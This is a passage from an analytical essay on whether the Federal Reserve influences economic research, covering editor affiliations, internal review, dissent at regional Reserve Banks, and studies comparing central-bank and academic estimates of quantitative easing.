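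He also estimated that there were 1,000 to 1,500 monetary economists in the country and that the Fed employed or contracted with at least 500 of them, which would be between a third and a half. He reached "a very significant majority" by adding people who had once worked for the Fed or hoped to, though the number who hoped to is unknown.

Grim reported that the Fed spent $389.2 million on "monetary and economic policy" in 2008. That total covers data gathering and analysis as well as research, so it doesn't show how much went to professors. Greenspan gave Congress more helpful figures in the 1990s. Over three years, the Fed awarded 305 contracts to 209 professors, worth $3 million in total. That is about $14,000 per professor, which seems too little to have influenced many of their opinions. Rob Johnson, a former economist for the Senate banking committee, told Grim that the money mattered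 less than belonging to a club and being invited to its conferences. Johnson thought the Fed was looking for the best talent and also quieting its critics.

Some of the people Grim interviewed described being shut out. The economist James Galbraith and two colleagues had found that in the year before a presidential election, the Fed ran tighter policy under Democratic presidents and looser policy under Republican ones. An academic journal rejected their paper in 2008. Galbraith had asked for an editor with no Fed affiliation, but the editor who handled the paper was a fellow at the Fed. This was a failure of procedure, but it doesn't show why the paper was rejected, since good journals reject most of what they receive. Paul Krugman had said in 2007 that the Fed stopped inviting him to its summer conference at Jackson Hole after he criticised Greenspan. He won the Nobel Prize a year later,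 so losing the invitation can't have hurt his career much, though a younger economist might reasonably have concluded that criticising the Fed could hurt theirs.

### The editors' answers

Robert King, by then editor in chief of the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, told the Huffington Post that the suggestion was "a silly one", at least in his experience. He pointed to a 1988 article in which he and Marvin Goodfriend, then a Richmond Fed economist, argued that there was little case for the Fed to lend to individual banks. The Richmond Fed later republished it. Lending to troubled banks is one of a central bank's oldest functions, so the article comes close to the kind of proposal White said he had never found in a Fed publication. It would be a counterexample if giving up a major function counts as restructuring.

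Stephen Williamson, a senior associate editor of the same journal and a paid consultant to two Reserve Banks, wrote to Grim that the Reserve Banks were fairly independent of the Board and competed with one another in ideas. He said that economists at the Minneapolis Fed had sharply criticised accepted policy in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the Fed had rewarded them for it. He added that he was happy to criticise the Fed himself, even though it paid him. Grim also printed a note from a former Fed economist who had worked there for more than ten years and did not want his name used. The economist said he "kept getting in trouble" for things he was proud of.

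King and Williamson were still consulting for the Fed, so they would be among the last to feel any pressure. In a comment on a post at Econlib (2009), White agreed that some consultants to the Reserve Banks criticised the Fed "on some margins", but thought this less true of the Board's consultants. He wrote that almost none in either group would consider a world without the Fed. White's claim is narrower than Grim's, and the evidence supports it better.

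### Common selection and the response to Grim

The overlap between editors and the Fed may only mean that journals and the Fed pick the same productive people, as White allows. Suppose every good monetary economist has a one-in-ten chance of a Fed visit or consultancy in any given year, whatever she writes. After 20 years, the chance that she has never had one is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent, so about 88 percent of a board of such economists would have had a Fed affiliation. The actual figure at the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* was 87 percent. The one-in-ten chance is invented, but the example shows that a very high count can arise without favouritism.

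This defence only covers how editors and visitors get their positions. Someone who earned both an editorship and a visiting position at the Fed on merit still has a reason to keep the Fed's goodwill. White also doubts that the Fed chooses visitors for ability alone. The Fed often lets visitors work on their own research, which would make little sense unless it already liked the kind of research they did. Economists who work on topics that interest the Fed would then get more invitations than equally able economists who don't.

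Economics bloggers were quick to mock Grim. In *Huffington Post Editorial Standards* (2009), Robert Waldmann stopped reading ("Nuff read") at the description of the *Journal of Monetary Economics* as a must-publish venue for rising economists. After a reader complained, he read the whole article and wrote a longer post, *Huffington Post Editorial Standards II* (2009). He pointed out that Grim's list of journals left out most of the top ones, including the *American Economic Review*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and *Econometrica*. Two journals on the list had only started publishing in 2009, so their editors could hardly have suppressed warnings about the 2008 crisis. Waldmann also objected that Grim treated the Fed as one disciplined organisation, and that many of the critics he quoted were not monetary economists. Yet Waldmann said he had no idea how much the Fed influenced debate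 in the profession, and he agreed that the profession was dangerously inbred.

His objections weaken Grim's survey more than White's, because White chose specialist journals, where Fed economists were most likely to publish, and claimed only that the Fed pervaded monetary economics.

Other blogs sided with Grim. Naked Capitalism's *Why Economists Rarely Say Bad Things About the Fed* accepted that young academics could not risk antagonizing the Fed. The 2009 Econlib post asked why economists, who are trained to think about incentives, should exempt themselves. It suggested that the Fed could ease some of the fears by inviting White and two others who wanted to end the Fed to its next Jackson Hole meeting.

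A blogger at Mother Jones (2009) found it plausible that the Fed has captured economists, but objected that the more they deny it, the truer it looks. This is a problem for Grim's version of the theory, which relied on interviews and affiliations, but the idea itself could be tested by following a group of young monetary economists for twenty years and checking whether those who criticised the Fed early on did worse than equally productive colleagues who did not. Neither White nor Grim attempted such a study.

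### More recent numbers

White's figures are more than twenty years old, and the Fed's research staff has grown a great deal since he collected them. The growth at the Board seems to have come mostly after the financial crisis. According to a Federal Reserve web page from January 2009, its three main research divisions had about 450 staff. Roughly half were PhD economists, which is close to White's 220. By December 2020, the Board had just over 400 economists, according to its *Meet the Economists* page. Axios' *Black economists make up only 1.5% of Fed staff* (2022) put the number at 429.

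In 2022 the Fed released figures on the makeup of its economists for the first time. BNN Bloomberg's *Fed Board Employs Just One Black Economist, Diversity Data Show* reported a total of 945 for the whole System, about evenly split between the Board and the Reserve Banks. That is nearly double White's 495. The number of economists grew faster at some Reserve Banks than across the System. White found 15 economists at the Philadelphia Fed, whose *Economist and Research Assistant Diversity Data* lists 60 with doctorates, and 19 at the Cleveland Fed, whose *Economist and Research Analyst Diversity* (2024) lists 42. Part of the increase may come from White's method, since he relied on websites he knew were incomplete, at least for visitors.

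The numbers may now be falling. The Free Beacon's *New Fed Chair Has Chance to Right-Size 'Disaster' of Bloated Staff* (2026), an openly hostile piece, reports that the Fed plans to cut its total workforce by 10 percent, with the cuts running into 2027, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mocked the Fed as a basic-income programme for academic economists.

Nobody seems to have repeated White's count of authors and editors. Claveau and Dion covered central banks generally, not just the Fed. *The Geography of Central Bank Research*, which tracks citations among 334,750 economics articles, finds that those with central bank authors receive more citations than similar work. White's journal returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Central Banking Research Is Increasingly Directed to Environment, Inequality, Gender, and Race*. If the trend in its title holds for the Fed, a recount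 today would have to handle many subjects that White's categories for monetary policy and monetary systems were not meant to cover.

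## Pre-publication review and dissent inside the Federal Reserve

Most of the Fed articles behind White's 74 percent figure came from the Fed's own periodicals. According to White, the Board's staff in Washington read every article in those periodicals before publication. If the staff removed criticism of the Fed, the lack of criticism in print is poor evidence of what Fed economists thought.

### How the Board cleared an article

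Reserve Banks sent articles written by their economists for the banks' journals to the Board in Washington, whose staff could mark passages for removal. Officials at the economist's own bank could also press for cuts. In interviews published in 2000, economists at the Chicago Fed said the review was meant to avoid statements that conflicted with national monetary policy. A review with that purpose could remove correct criticism of the policy as well as mistakes.

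White's evidence that people actually deleted material comes from two sources. The first is Robert Auerbach, the former congressional investigator, who had also worked as an economist at a Reserve Bank. In 1985 he wrote that his bank cleared research through the Board and "persuaded" (his quotation marks) economists to delete material that officials did not like, though they did not change all of it. This is first-hand evidence about one bank. Auerbach also claimed that censorship affected a significant portion of what the Fed's research departments published, which is more than an economist at one bank could observe directly.

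The second source, a well-known academic whom White does not name, told him that he had written an article for a Reserve Bank's journal as a visiting scholar, and that the Board's reviewers cut a passage criticising Fed policy of fifty years earlier. The story is second-hand and nobody can check it. If true, it is more worrying than Auerbach's, because the passage can't have threatened current policy.

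White guesses that most contributors learned to leave such passages out. If the Board's reviewers rarely deleted anything, they may have been tolerant, or contributors may have known what to avoid.

It is also unclear when the practice stopped. Bordo and Prescott (2019), in *Federal Reserve Structure, Economic Ideas, and Monetary and Financial Policy*, write that the Board began reviewing Reserve Bank publications under Arthur Burns, chairman from 1970 to 1978, and stopped under Alan Greenspan. In a later version, they date the end to the 1990s. In 2005, White described the review as still in force, relying partly on the interviews published in 2000. He may have been describing a practice that had just ended, or compulsory clearance may have ended while a looser review continued.

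The Fed's current published rules on what staff may say in public mostly concern confidential information. In June 2011 the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates, adopted a policy on how staff who see its confidential information should deal with the public. The policy is still listed in the FOMC's 2026 rule book. In the preamble, the FOMC states that it does not intend the policy to inhibit staff from doing economic research or distributing it widely. Because the policy is about confidential information, it doesn't settle who, if anyone, at the Board reads a Reserve Bank article before release. The survey by Fabo and colleagues found that review by management is common at other central banks.

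### Did the Board punish critical banks through their budgets?

The Board also has power over the Reserve Banks' budgets, which need its approval as well as that of each bank's directors. It can dismiss any Reserve Bank officer. In *Research activities and budget allocations among Federal Reserve Banks*, Toma and Toma (1985) argued that the Board used the budgets to control what the banks published.

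The Tomas started from a general theory of bureaucracy, in which a head office wants its divisions to produce information that helps it and cuts the funds of those that embarrass it. The theory predicts that a Reserve Bank's budget will fall after it starts publishing criticism. To test this, they reviewed the Reserve Banks' research publications and identified two banks that had begun to give the Fed what they called "adverse publicity". White names them as St. Louis and Minneapolis. The Tomas found that both banks' budgets fell after the research changed.

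Rolnick (1985) challenged the claim about Minneapolis in a three-page comment under the same title, and the Tomas published a reply. Arthur Rolnick worked at the Minneapolis Fed, so he knew the bank well but was hardly impartial. If he was right, the theory rests on St. Louis alone, and one bank is very little evidence for a general claim.

Even two banks are a small sample. If each bank's budget were equally likely to rise or fall for unrelated reasons, both would fall a quarter of the time. Reserve Banks also clear cheques and examine commercial banks, so their budgets could change for many reasons unrelated to research. If research took 5 percent of a bank's budget, cutting it by a fifth would lower the total by only 1 percent, and a small change in the cost of clearing cheques could hide that fall or produce a similar one. The Tomas were writing soon after a 1980 law required the Fed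 to decide how to price its payment services, so this part of its business was changing anyway.

Even if the Board meant to punish Minneapolis, it didn't stop the research. Of the five most cited articles that Minneapolis economists published in the bank's *Quarterly Review* before 1991, three came out after the Tomas' paper.

The Board could also damage a research department's reputation. The Chicago economists told interviewers that the Board graded the departments from A to D and could lower a grade if it thought a bank's articles fell short of academic standards. Chicago's department had an A. The banks did not always accept the Board's judgments, which suggests they had some power to resist.

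### Monetarism at St. Louis

Bordo and Prescott see the St. Louis and Minneapolis Feds as success stories. They argue that having twelve semi-independent Reserve Banks lets new ideas compete and so reduces groupthink. They think colleagues in a centralised agency would be more likely to treat public disagreement as disloyalty.

In 1958 D. C. Johns, the president of the St. Louis Fed, felt that the Board was ignoring his opinions. He hired Homer Jones, who had taught Milton Friedman, as research director. Under Jones and a series of sympathetic presidents, the bank became the Fed's centre of monetarism, the school that attributes inflation mainly to growth in the supply of money. Monetarists start from the equation

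M × V = P × Y

where M is the amount of money, V is how often an average dollar is spent in a year, P is the price level and Y is the amount the economy produces. If V is steady, and money grows by 8 percent while output grows by 3 percent, prices must rise by about 5 percent.

Monetarists thought the short-term interest rates and bank reserves the Board watched were misleading. Lenders charge more interest when they expect inflation, so a high interest rate can look like tight policy even while the money supply is growing fast. In 1968 two economists at the St. Louis Fed, Leonall Andersen and Jerry Jordan, published evidence in the bank's *Review* that monetary policy affected the economy more strongly and more quickly than fiscal policy did. The academics then building the Board's large model tended toward the opposite view.

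Some governors and Board staff wanted the whole Fed to speak with one voice. William McChesney Martin, the chairman, resisted them, and one of his aides told *Business Week* in 1967 that Martin had refused to let anyone clamp down on Jones. Burns was less tolerant, but Darryl Francis, by then president of the St. Louis Fed, stood by his researchers and had the backing of his directors.

Economists at the Board did take up the argument. Bordo and Prescott found that 14 of the 55 papers in one staff series from 1965 to 1969 dealt with monetarist topics, and some of these criticised monetarism. In the 1970s the figure was 32 of 334 across three series, though by then the Board was publishing many more papers on unrelated subjects. The committee that set policy was much less interested. In October 1979, more than twenty years after Jones arrived, a new chairman, Paul Volcker, announced that the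 Fed would target the money supply and let interest rates move freely. Short-term rates reached 21 percent in 1981 and unemployment reached 10.8 percent in 1982, but inflation fell sharply.

In the 1980s the velocity of money became erratic, so money growth was no longer a reliable guide to inflation. Economists at the St. Louis Fed made fewer proposals for money-growth rules, and by 2005 White thought that the bank's staff no longer produced distinctly monetarist work. This looks more like economists responding to evidence than the bank giving in to Washington.

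### Rational expectations at Minneapolis

In 1970 John Kareken, a professor at the University of Minnesota who advised the Minneapolis Fed, formed a group to build a model of the economy and use it to find the best policy. The group included Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace. They then read a draft by the economist Robert Lucas and concluded that their project could not work.

Lucas assumed rational expectations, meaning that people forecast inflation as well as they can from what they know, including what they know about the central bank. Suppose that in past data, unemployment fell by half a point whenever inflation rose by one point, because workers didn't expect the inflation. A model fitted to those data would imply that the Fed could lower unemployment by 2 points by accepting 4 points more inflation. But if the Fed does this regularly, workers will come to expect the extra inflation,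 as Kydland and Prescott argued, and the Fed will end up with 4 points more inflation and no lasting fall in unemployment.

The Board's own model had the same weakness, so this was a serious criticism of how the Fed made policy. It also made the central bank's credibility important. Friedman had advised lowering money growth gradually, and Burns's Fed tried to. Bordo and Prescott believe this failed because the public rightly doubted that the Fed would persist once unemployment rose. They think Volcker succeeded because people came to believe he would keep going.

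The Minneapolis ideas had little effect on policy in the 1970s, but they changed how economists work. By the 1980s roughly a fifth to a quarter of the Board's working papers cited at least one of five economists linked to this research. Sargent and Christopher Sims, another adviser to the bank, won Nobel prizes in 2011.

The Minneapolis Fed's share of the credit for this is harder to judge. Its leading advisers were professors at the University of Minnesota, and economists at Chicago, Carnegie-Mellon and Rochester were developing similar methods, so the Fed might have learned the same things from academic journals. But the bank gave these professors contact with policymakers, and its presidents raised the professors' arguments at the committee's meetings.

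### Why a head office might let its critics publish

A head office that benefits from research in the long run may want to suppress a particular paper. *Federal Reserve Structure and the Production of Monetary Policy Ideas* (Bordo and Prescott, 2023) describes this as another time-consistency problem, like the temptation to break a promise of low inflation.

In their model, researchers work harder if they expect to publish, because publication brings them recognition. A useful published result is worth *v* to headquarters. Some results also cause political trouble that costs *z*, which is more than they are worth. Headquarters can block such a result, but overruling the researchers costs it *α*. It cannot bind itself in advance, and once it blocks a paper, researchers stop trusting it. It will therefore publish an embarrassing result only if

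v − z + βW_d ≥ −α + βW_n

Here β is the weight headquarters gives to next year relative to this year. W_d is the value of a future in which researchers expect everything to be published, and W_n is the value of one in which they expect headquarters to block papers.

As an invented example, let *v* be 10 and *z* be 14, so that publishing an embarrassing result means a net loss of 4, and suppose one useful result in five is embarrassing. Researchers get a useful result half the time if they expect to publish everything, and 40 percent of the time if they expect blocking. If overruling them carries no other penalty, openness is worth an average of 3.6 a year and blocking 3.2, a difference of 0.4. If each year counts for 90 percent of the one before, the future gains from openness add up to 3.6. Headquarters still blocks today's embarrassing paper, because the loss of 4 it avoids is larger than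 the future gains it gives up.

Now suppose headquarters loses 1 by overruling the researcher, because the researcher works for a bank with its own president and directors. Blocking the paper then gains headquarters only 3, while the future gains from openness rise to about 4.3 because a policy of blocking would now bring larger losses, so headquarters allows publication.

Bordo and Prescott think the Reserve Banks' structure gives the Fed a high *α*, and a case at the Richmond Fed fits the model well. In 1986 the Fed did not announce its interest rate decisions, and the Board had fought a long legal battle to keep the rate-setting committee's records secret. Marvin Goodfriend, a Richmond economist, argued in a paper that the case for this secrecy was weak. The Board disapproved strongly, but Richmond supported him and made the paper public. When the committee began announcing its decisions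 in 1994, the markets suffered little harm. Alfred Broaddus, a former Richmond president, described the Board's disapproval in a book in Goodfriend's honour, so he was well informed but sympathetic to Goodfriend.

The model also implies that if *z* is large enough, headquarters will block the paper whatever *α* is. Researchers are therefore least protected when their criticism would do the most political damage.

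### Structure or luck

Robert Hetzel's 2023 article *What Is the Monetary Standard?* suggests that the dissent at St. Louis may have been a historical accident. The bank happened to have directors willing to appoint presidents who would challenge the rest of the Fed, and those directors let two research directors, Jones and Anatol Balbach, build a department that could support the challenge.

Evidence from other Reserve Banks gives Hetzel some support. Malcolm Bryan, president of the Atlanta Fed in the 1950s and early 1960s, also held monetarist views, but those views disappeared from the bank when he retired. Jerry Jordan later became president of the Cleveland Fed, where he favoured a larger role for competitive markets in money. White found only one economist on Jordan's staff who had published similar views, so a dissenting president isn't enough to produce a dissenting research department.

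But the Fed had several such accidents. Besides St. Louis, Minneapolis and Richmond, the Cleveland Fed under Lee Hoskins argued for a firm commitment to stable prices around 1990, long before the Fed adopted its 2 percent target in 2012. A system with twelve presidents has more chances of producing an unusual one than a system with a single head. I put more weight on this than on the claim that the structure guarantees debate, because many Reserve Banks never developed a distinctive school of thought.

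Bordo and Prescott, who defend the independence of Reserve Banks, are not detached judges either. Michael Bordo is a professor at Rutgers, but Edward S. Prescott (not the Edward Prescott of the time-consistency problem) works for the Cleveland Fed. Their examples also don't answer White's narrower complaint. Monetarists in St. Louis and rational expectations economists in Minneapolis wanted the Fed to run monetary policy differently, which is different from asking whether the country needs a Fed.

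### Dissent in print since 2021

In a 2021 Board paper, Jeremy Rudd, an economist on the Board's staff, doubted that the public's expectations of inflation do much to determine it. The idea that they do had begun as dissent, as a central part of the Minneapolis critique, but by 2021 it was part of the standard view. Rudd's paper is good evidence that Board economists can question the assumptions behind policy, though it can't show how many other papers were abandoned.

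The Board makes such papers easier to tolerate by disowning their conclusions in advance. In a 2013 copy of the Federal Reserve's *Working Papers* page, the notice for one series states that the conclusions are the authors' and do not indicate agreement by the Board or by other research staff. Such a disclaimer lowers the political cost of publishing, which is *z* in Bordo and Prescott's model.

Hetzel's 2023 article, published in the St. Louis Fed's *Review*, criticises the Fed more broadly. He objects that the Fed blames economic instability on outside shocks and presents its own policy as the remedy. The Fed raises interest rates when the economy grows too fast, and its decisions then affect growth, so rates and growth move together whether the Fed is steadying the economy or disturbing it. Hetzel says the Fed is still largely at the "trust me" stage, and he wants it to explain how it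 tells the two cases apart and to compare its past policies by their results.

Hetzel had retired from the Richmond Fed by then, so he no longer risked losing a promotion, though he was a visiting scholar at the Chicago Fed. His earlier record is better evidence that the Fed tolerated dissent. White cites, as a rare example, a 1997 article in which Hetzel, still a Fed employee, favoured having Congress impose a rule on monetary policy.

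Running a research department can also lead to a seat on the Board. In *The Role of Economic Research in Central Banking*, a speech in Morocco, Waller (2025) described his path from professor to Fed research director to member of the committee that sets interest rates, where he now uses more research than he produces. A governor with that background should be able to recognise good research even when he dislikes it.

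### Pressure from politicians

While Burns was chairman, Wright Patman and others in Congress were still attacking the Fed. Bordo and Prescott think the Board was right to worry that these critics would use its public disagreements with the Reserve Banks against it. Political pressure on the Fed can therefore become pressure on its economists, even if no politician asks for changes to a paper.

More recently, some politicians have objected to the subjects that Reserve Banks take up. In April 2022 Senator Pat Toomey, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, criticised the Minneapolis Fed. The Senate Banking Committee (2022) release quotes Charles Plosser, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, who complained that Minneapolis was in effect lobbying for a specific education proposal. It also cites a think tank's report on whether the Reserve Banks' research had suffered from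 "mission creep".

Lobbying and research raise different problems. A Reserve Bank president who campaigns for a law uses the bank's standing to influence Congress, while an economist who studies schools may only be working outside the Fed's main job. Legislators can reasonably ask whether a central bank should pay for either, but treating them as the same offence gives a cautious research director a reason to avoid any subject that might attract a senator's attention.

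## Studies of quantitative easing by central bankers and by academics

Stories about single papers, such as Goodfriend's on secrecy, can't show whether central bank research as a whole leans one way. That requires comparing many papers on the same question from inside and outside central banks. After 2008, economists in both groups estimated how much the bond purchases known as quantitative easing had raised output and prices, and Fabo and colleagues collected and compared the estimates.

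Three of the four economists who wrote the study held central bank posts when the ECB issued it as a working paper in August 2021. Brian Fabo worked for the National Bank of Slovakia, Martina Jančoková worked for the ECB, and Ľuboš Pástor, a professor at the University of Chicago, sat on the Slovak bank's board. Only Elisabeth Kempf, also at Chicago, listed no central bank post. The *Journal of Monetary Economics* published the study the same year, although Grim had found that everyone on its editorial board had past or present ties to the Fed. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of his charge. However, the published version no longer had the study's original subtitle, "Conflicts of Interest in Economic Research".

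### Finding and coding the studies

In the summer of 2019 the team searched two indexes of research papers for 40 phrases such as "quantitative easing GDP". Two economists separately checked every paper on the first ten pages of results. The team then looked through the papers cited by the chosen ones and the papers that cited the chosen ones, and repeated this step once. They kept 54 papers, all released before July 2018, that made an original estimate of the effect on output or prices in the United States, the United Kingdom or the euro area. About four-fifths studied QE itself, and the rest studied related programmes, such as long-term loans to commercial banks.

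The 54 papers had 116 different authors. The team sorted them by their main employer when the paper first came out, and counted everyone who did not work for a central bank as an academic. They counted each employee of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, as half a central banker. In their list, 20 papers had only central bank authors, 21 were mixed, and 13 had only academic authors.

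From each paper, the researchers took the result presented as the main one. They recorded the effect at its peak and at the end of the period studied. Because programmes differed in size, the researchers also divided each effect by programme size to get the effect of purchases worth 1 percent of annual GDP.

The first round of British QE came to about 13 percent of GDP. Two central bank economists, Christiane Baumeister and Luca Benati, estimated that it raised output by 1.06 percent at the peak, or about 0.08 percent for each 1 percent of GDP spent. A paper by four academics estimated a peak effect of 0.05 percent, or about 0.004 percent for each 1 percent of GDP, which is about one-twentieth as large.

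### The gaps in size and significance

On average, QE worth 1 percent of GDP raised output by 0.24 percent and prices by 0.19 percent at the peak. Papers with at least one central bank author reported much larger effects than papers with none. Effects in this table are in percent, for purchases worth 1 percent of GDP, with medians in brackets.

| Finding | With a central bank author | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
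| Peak effect on output | 0.28 (0.18) | 0.11 (0.10) |
| Effect on output at the end of the period | 0.18 (0.06) | 0.04 (0.01) |
| Peak effect on prices | 0.24 (0.15) | 0.05 (0.04) |
| Effect on prices at the end of the period | 0.18 (0.11) | −0.01 (0.01) |
| Share finding a significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |
| Share finding a significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

To allow for other differences between the papers, Fabo and colleagues fitted the equation

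y_ij = α_j + β × CB_i + γ′X_i + ε_ij

where y_ij is the effect that paper *i* reports for country *j*, and CB_i is the share of the paper's authors who work for central banks. The term α_j gives each country its own average, X_i covers the number of authors and their experience, and ε_ij is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The number of interest is β, the gap between a paper written wholly inside central banks and one written wholly outside.

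For the peak effect on output, β was 0.164 in the simplest version and 0.152 with everything included. The second figure is nearly two-thirds of the average effect. Its p-value was 0.052, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 5 times in 100 if there were no real difference between the groups. This is just above the 0.05 threshold below which economists usually call a result statistically significant. The gap for prices was larger, at 0.201, and the evidence for it was much stronger, with a p-value of 0.004. The gap in the effect on output at the end of the period was not significant when the team measured the effect of whole programmes instead of dividing it by programme size.

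The contrast between 100 and 50 percent is the study's most quotable result, but it is based on very few academic estimates. Statistical significance was reported for only 41 estimates of the effect on output. The averages imply that about ten of these were wholly academic, so the 50 percent is about five out of ten. Two of the five that found no significant effect come from a single paper, which covered both Britain and the United States.

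Central bankers were also 20 percentage points less likely than academics to use the strict 95 percent standard for significance, though this difference is itself only weakly significant. Fabo and colleagues accepted each author's own judgment of whether a result was significant. Suppose a paper estimates an effect of 0.20 with a standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, of 0.15. A 68 percent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.35 and excludes zero, so the author can report a significant effect. A 95 percent interval runs from −0.09 to 0.49 and includes zero. Some of the gap in reported significance between the two groups may therefore come from the choice of standard.

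Central bankers also made more use of models that derive the whole economy from assumptions about how households and firms behave, while academics made more use of purely statistical models, which extract patterns from past data. Both kinds leave plenty of room for an author who wants a particular result to influence the findings. When the team compared papers that used the same kind of model, central bankers still reported larger effects, so model choice doesn't explain the gap. Quality doesn't explain it either, at least as measured by publication and citations. The two groups' papers were about equally likely to be published, in journals of similar standing, and the gap hardly changed when the team gave more weight to papers with more citations.

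The team found no sign that central bankers defend their own institution in particular. If they did, Bank of England economists should be most favourable about British QE and Fed economists about American QE. The test had little statistical power because few papers cover more than one country, but the result is more consistent with a general belief in central banking than with loyalty to one employer.

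### The language of the abstracts

Authors can also describe the same number in stronger or weaker terms. For each abstract, Fabo and colleagues subtracted the share of adjectives that were weak ("small", "negligible") from the share that were strong ("large", "sizable"). Papers written wholly inside central banks scored 0.056 higher. In an abstract with 18 adjectives, that is one more strong adjective or one fewer weak one.

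The difference in language was large by the standards of the sample and clearly significant. Central bankers used somewhat more favourable language than academics even for effects of the same size, though this result weakened once the team allowed for the effects on prices. The team had written the word list themselves, and two ready-made lists showed no significant difference. They had a decent reason to ignore one of these, which was built for company reports and treats the word "argument" as negative.

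### Promotions

To see whether career concerns might have influenced the findings, the team recorded each central bank author's first change of post after the paper came out. They ranked job titles from 1 (economist) to 6 (director, chief economist or deputy governor). This gave 33 author-paper pairs, covering 27 people, with 19 promotions, 4 demotions and 10 moves at the same rank.

Authors who reported larger effects of quantitative easing on output advanced further in their careers. An increase of one standard deviation in the reported effect, about 1.2 percentage points of output, was associated with a gain of 0.59 of a rank, a bit more than half the step from economist to senior economist. The association was stronger among senior staff.

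This result fits an explanation based on incentives best, but it is fragile. The 0.59 comes from an equation with about a dozen estimated coefficients and only 31 observations. Without the controls, the gain was about a third of a rank. The result also depends on excluding authors whose CVs showed no change of post within five years. The team excluded them because many people don't keep their online CVs up to date, but this also removes anyone who was passed over for promotion. When the team included these authors, the link was no longer significant. The team also found no significant link between promotions and the reported effect on prices, although prices are the main concern of most central banks.

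The link could also have an innocent cause. Papers that find larger effects might be easier to publish, and publication might earn the promotion. Fabo and colleagues checked for this, and the link remained. They could not check whether employees who are devoted to the bank both work harder for it and view its policies more favorably.

### The Bundesbank

If staff follow the views of their managers, researchers at a central bank whose managers dislike QE should report smaller effects. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was the obvious test case because its president, Jens Weidmann, publicly opposed the ECB's purchases, and his predecessor, Axel Weber, reportedly left his ECB post over the policy.

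The estimates fit the prediction. Bundesbank papers' estimates of a whole programme's peak effect on output were 0.88 percentage points lower than academics' estimates. Estimates from other euro area central banks were 0.44 points higher than academics', and those from central banks outside the euro area were 0.69 points higher.

But the sample contained only four Bundesbank papers, and only two of them estimated an effect on output. The difference between the Bundesbank and its neighbours was not significant on the team's preferred test. The Bundesbank's estimates of the effect on prices were higher than those of academics. The team's explanation is that Germans mostly worried that QE would shift money between countries or cause too much inflation, and did not think it was too weak to raise prices. This is plausible, but the team offered it after seeing the results.

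Even a solid result would not have shown whether the Bundesbank's managers pressured its researchers, because economists who distrust QE may well prefer to work for a bank whose managers distrust it too, and their papers would then look the same without any pressure.

### What the heads of research reported

In July 2020 the team wrote to 54 heads of research at central banks, including those at the Federal Reserve Board and all twelve Reserve Banks. It asked how their banks chose, reviewed and released papers, and promised not to publish individual answers. Twenty-five replied, but one asked to withdraw after the first version of the study appeared. The remaining 24 banks employed more than 750 researchers.

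Management assigned topics at least sometimes at 17 of the 24 central banks, and often at 5. More commonly, researchers and managers agreed on a topic. The head of research approved every paper before release at 16 banks, and the board approved papers at least sometimes at 8. University managers do not assign topics or approve papers in this way.

The survey also asked why a bank might refuse to release a paper. The most common reason was poor methods or data. The second was that the results were "not robust or not significant", which was at least sometimes a reason at 18 banks. A bank that holds back insignificant results will publish mostly significant ones, even if nobody there cares whether QE looks good. If the banks in the QE sample had such a rule, it could explain much of the 100 percent figure.

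The survey shows that managers at many banks have the means to influence findings, but it is not known whether they use them. Fabo and colleagues point out that the banks that answered the survey overlap only modestly with those that produced the QE papers. They also count both research directors and senior officials as "management", although a research director may mostly help staff write better papers.

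### Prior beliefs

"Fifty Shades of QE" offers the benign explanation that economists who believe in policy join central banks and sceptics stay away. This would explain why the two groups' studies differ in effect size and language, and why central bank economists don't especially favour their own bank.

Economists' beliefs explain promotions less well, unless managers also prefer people who share their own beliefs. In that case, belief and incentive become harder to separate. A bank that hires and promotes believers in quantitative easing will produce optimistic research even if none of its economists feels pressed to change a result.

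Fabo and colleagues do not say that central bank research is biased. They allow that academics may be the ones who are wrong, and they say readers should not discount what central banks publish. Outside reviewers of the World Bank and the Bank for International Settlements had already been blunter about those institutions.

### Arguments over the coding

The team put its data online in October 2020 and invited scrutiny. Every emailed comment came from a current or former central banker or a policy economist. Most were about judgment calls, such as whether to count a paper that covered only the four largest euro area countries.

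In a more serious error, the team read the inflation figures in an ECB paper by Philippe Andrade and four colleagues as quarterly rates. A discussant at a conference asked Andrade and his colleagues, who confirmed that the rates were annual. The ECB's purchases had therefore raised prices by about 1.1 percent, not the 4.3 percent the team had recorded.

Fabo and colleagues kept the 4.3 in their main analysis because the paper did not state the units and a reader could not have known them. This is a strange choice, since they were asking what researchers had found. They also reran everything with most of the suggested changes, including this one. The gap between central bankers' and academics' estimates of the effect on output fell from 0.164 to 0.148. The share of papers finding a significant effect on output fell from 100 to 95 percent for central bankers and rose from 50 to 55 percent for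 academics. The overall pattern held, though results lost some significance in 20 of 57 calculations and gained some in 2.

### Weale and Wieladek's objection

By 2022, the House of Lords committee's report on QE and the Bank of England's evaluation office had both referred to the finding. That November, Weale and Wieladek (2022) argued in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* that a few extreme papers had produced the gap.

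Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek disclosed that they had an interest in the matter. Weale had sat on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, and he and Wieladek, then a Bank economist, had written one of the 54 papers. Their paper reported one of the five largest peak effects on output. But their argument uses published data and standard methods, so others can check it.

The original study used ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit an equation to data. It finds the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Squaring gives points far from the line a lot of influence, because an error of 10 counts a hundred times as much as an error of 1. When the equation only compares two groups, the result is the difference between their averages.

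In an invented example, five central bank papers find effects of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, and five academic papers find effects of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are 0.4 and 0.1, so least squares gives a gap of 0.3. The medians are 0.2 and 0.1, so a method that compares medians gives a gap of 0.1. A method that ignored the 1.4 would give a gap of 0.05.

Weale and Wieladek tried both kinds of alternative. Median regression minimizes the sum of the absolute errors instead of the sum of their squares. The MM estimator, and a related estimator for equations that include country averages, give a paper less weight the further it lies from the rest, and can give it no weight at all. These are their results for the simplest equation, with p-values in brackets.

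| Method | Gap in peak effect on output | Gap in peak effect on prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | 0.164 (0.02) | 0.195 (0.01) |
| Least squares without the outliers | 0.103 (0.04) | 0.132 (0.003) |
| Median regression | 0.062 (0.32) | 0.102 (0.10) |
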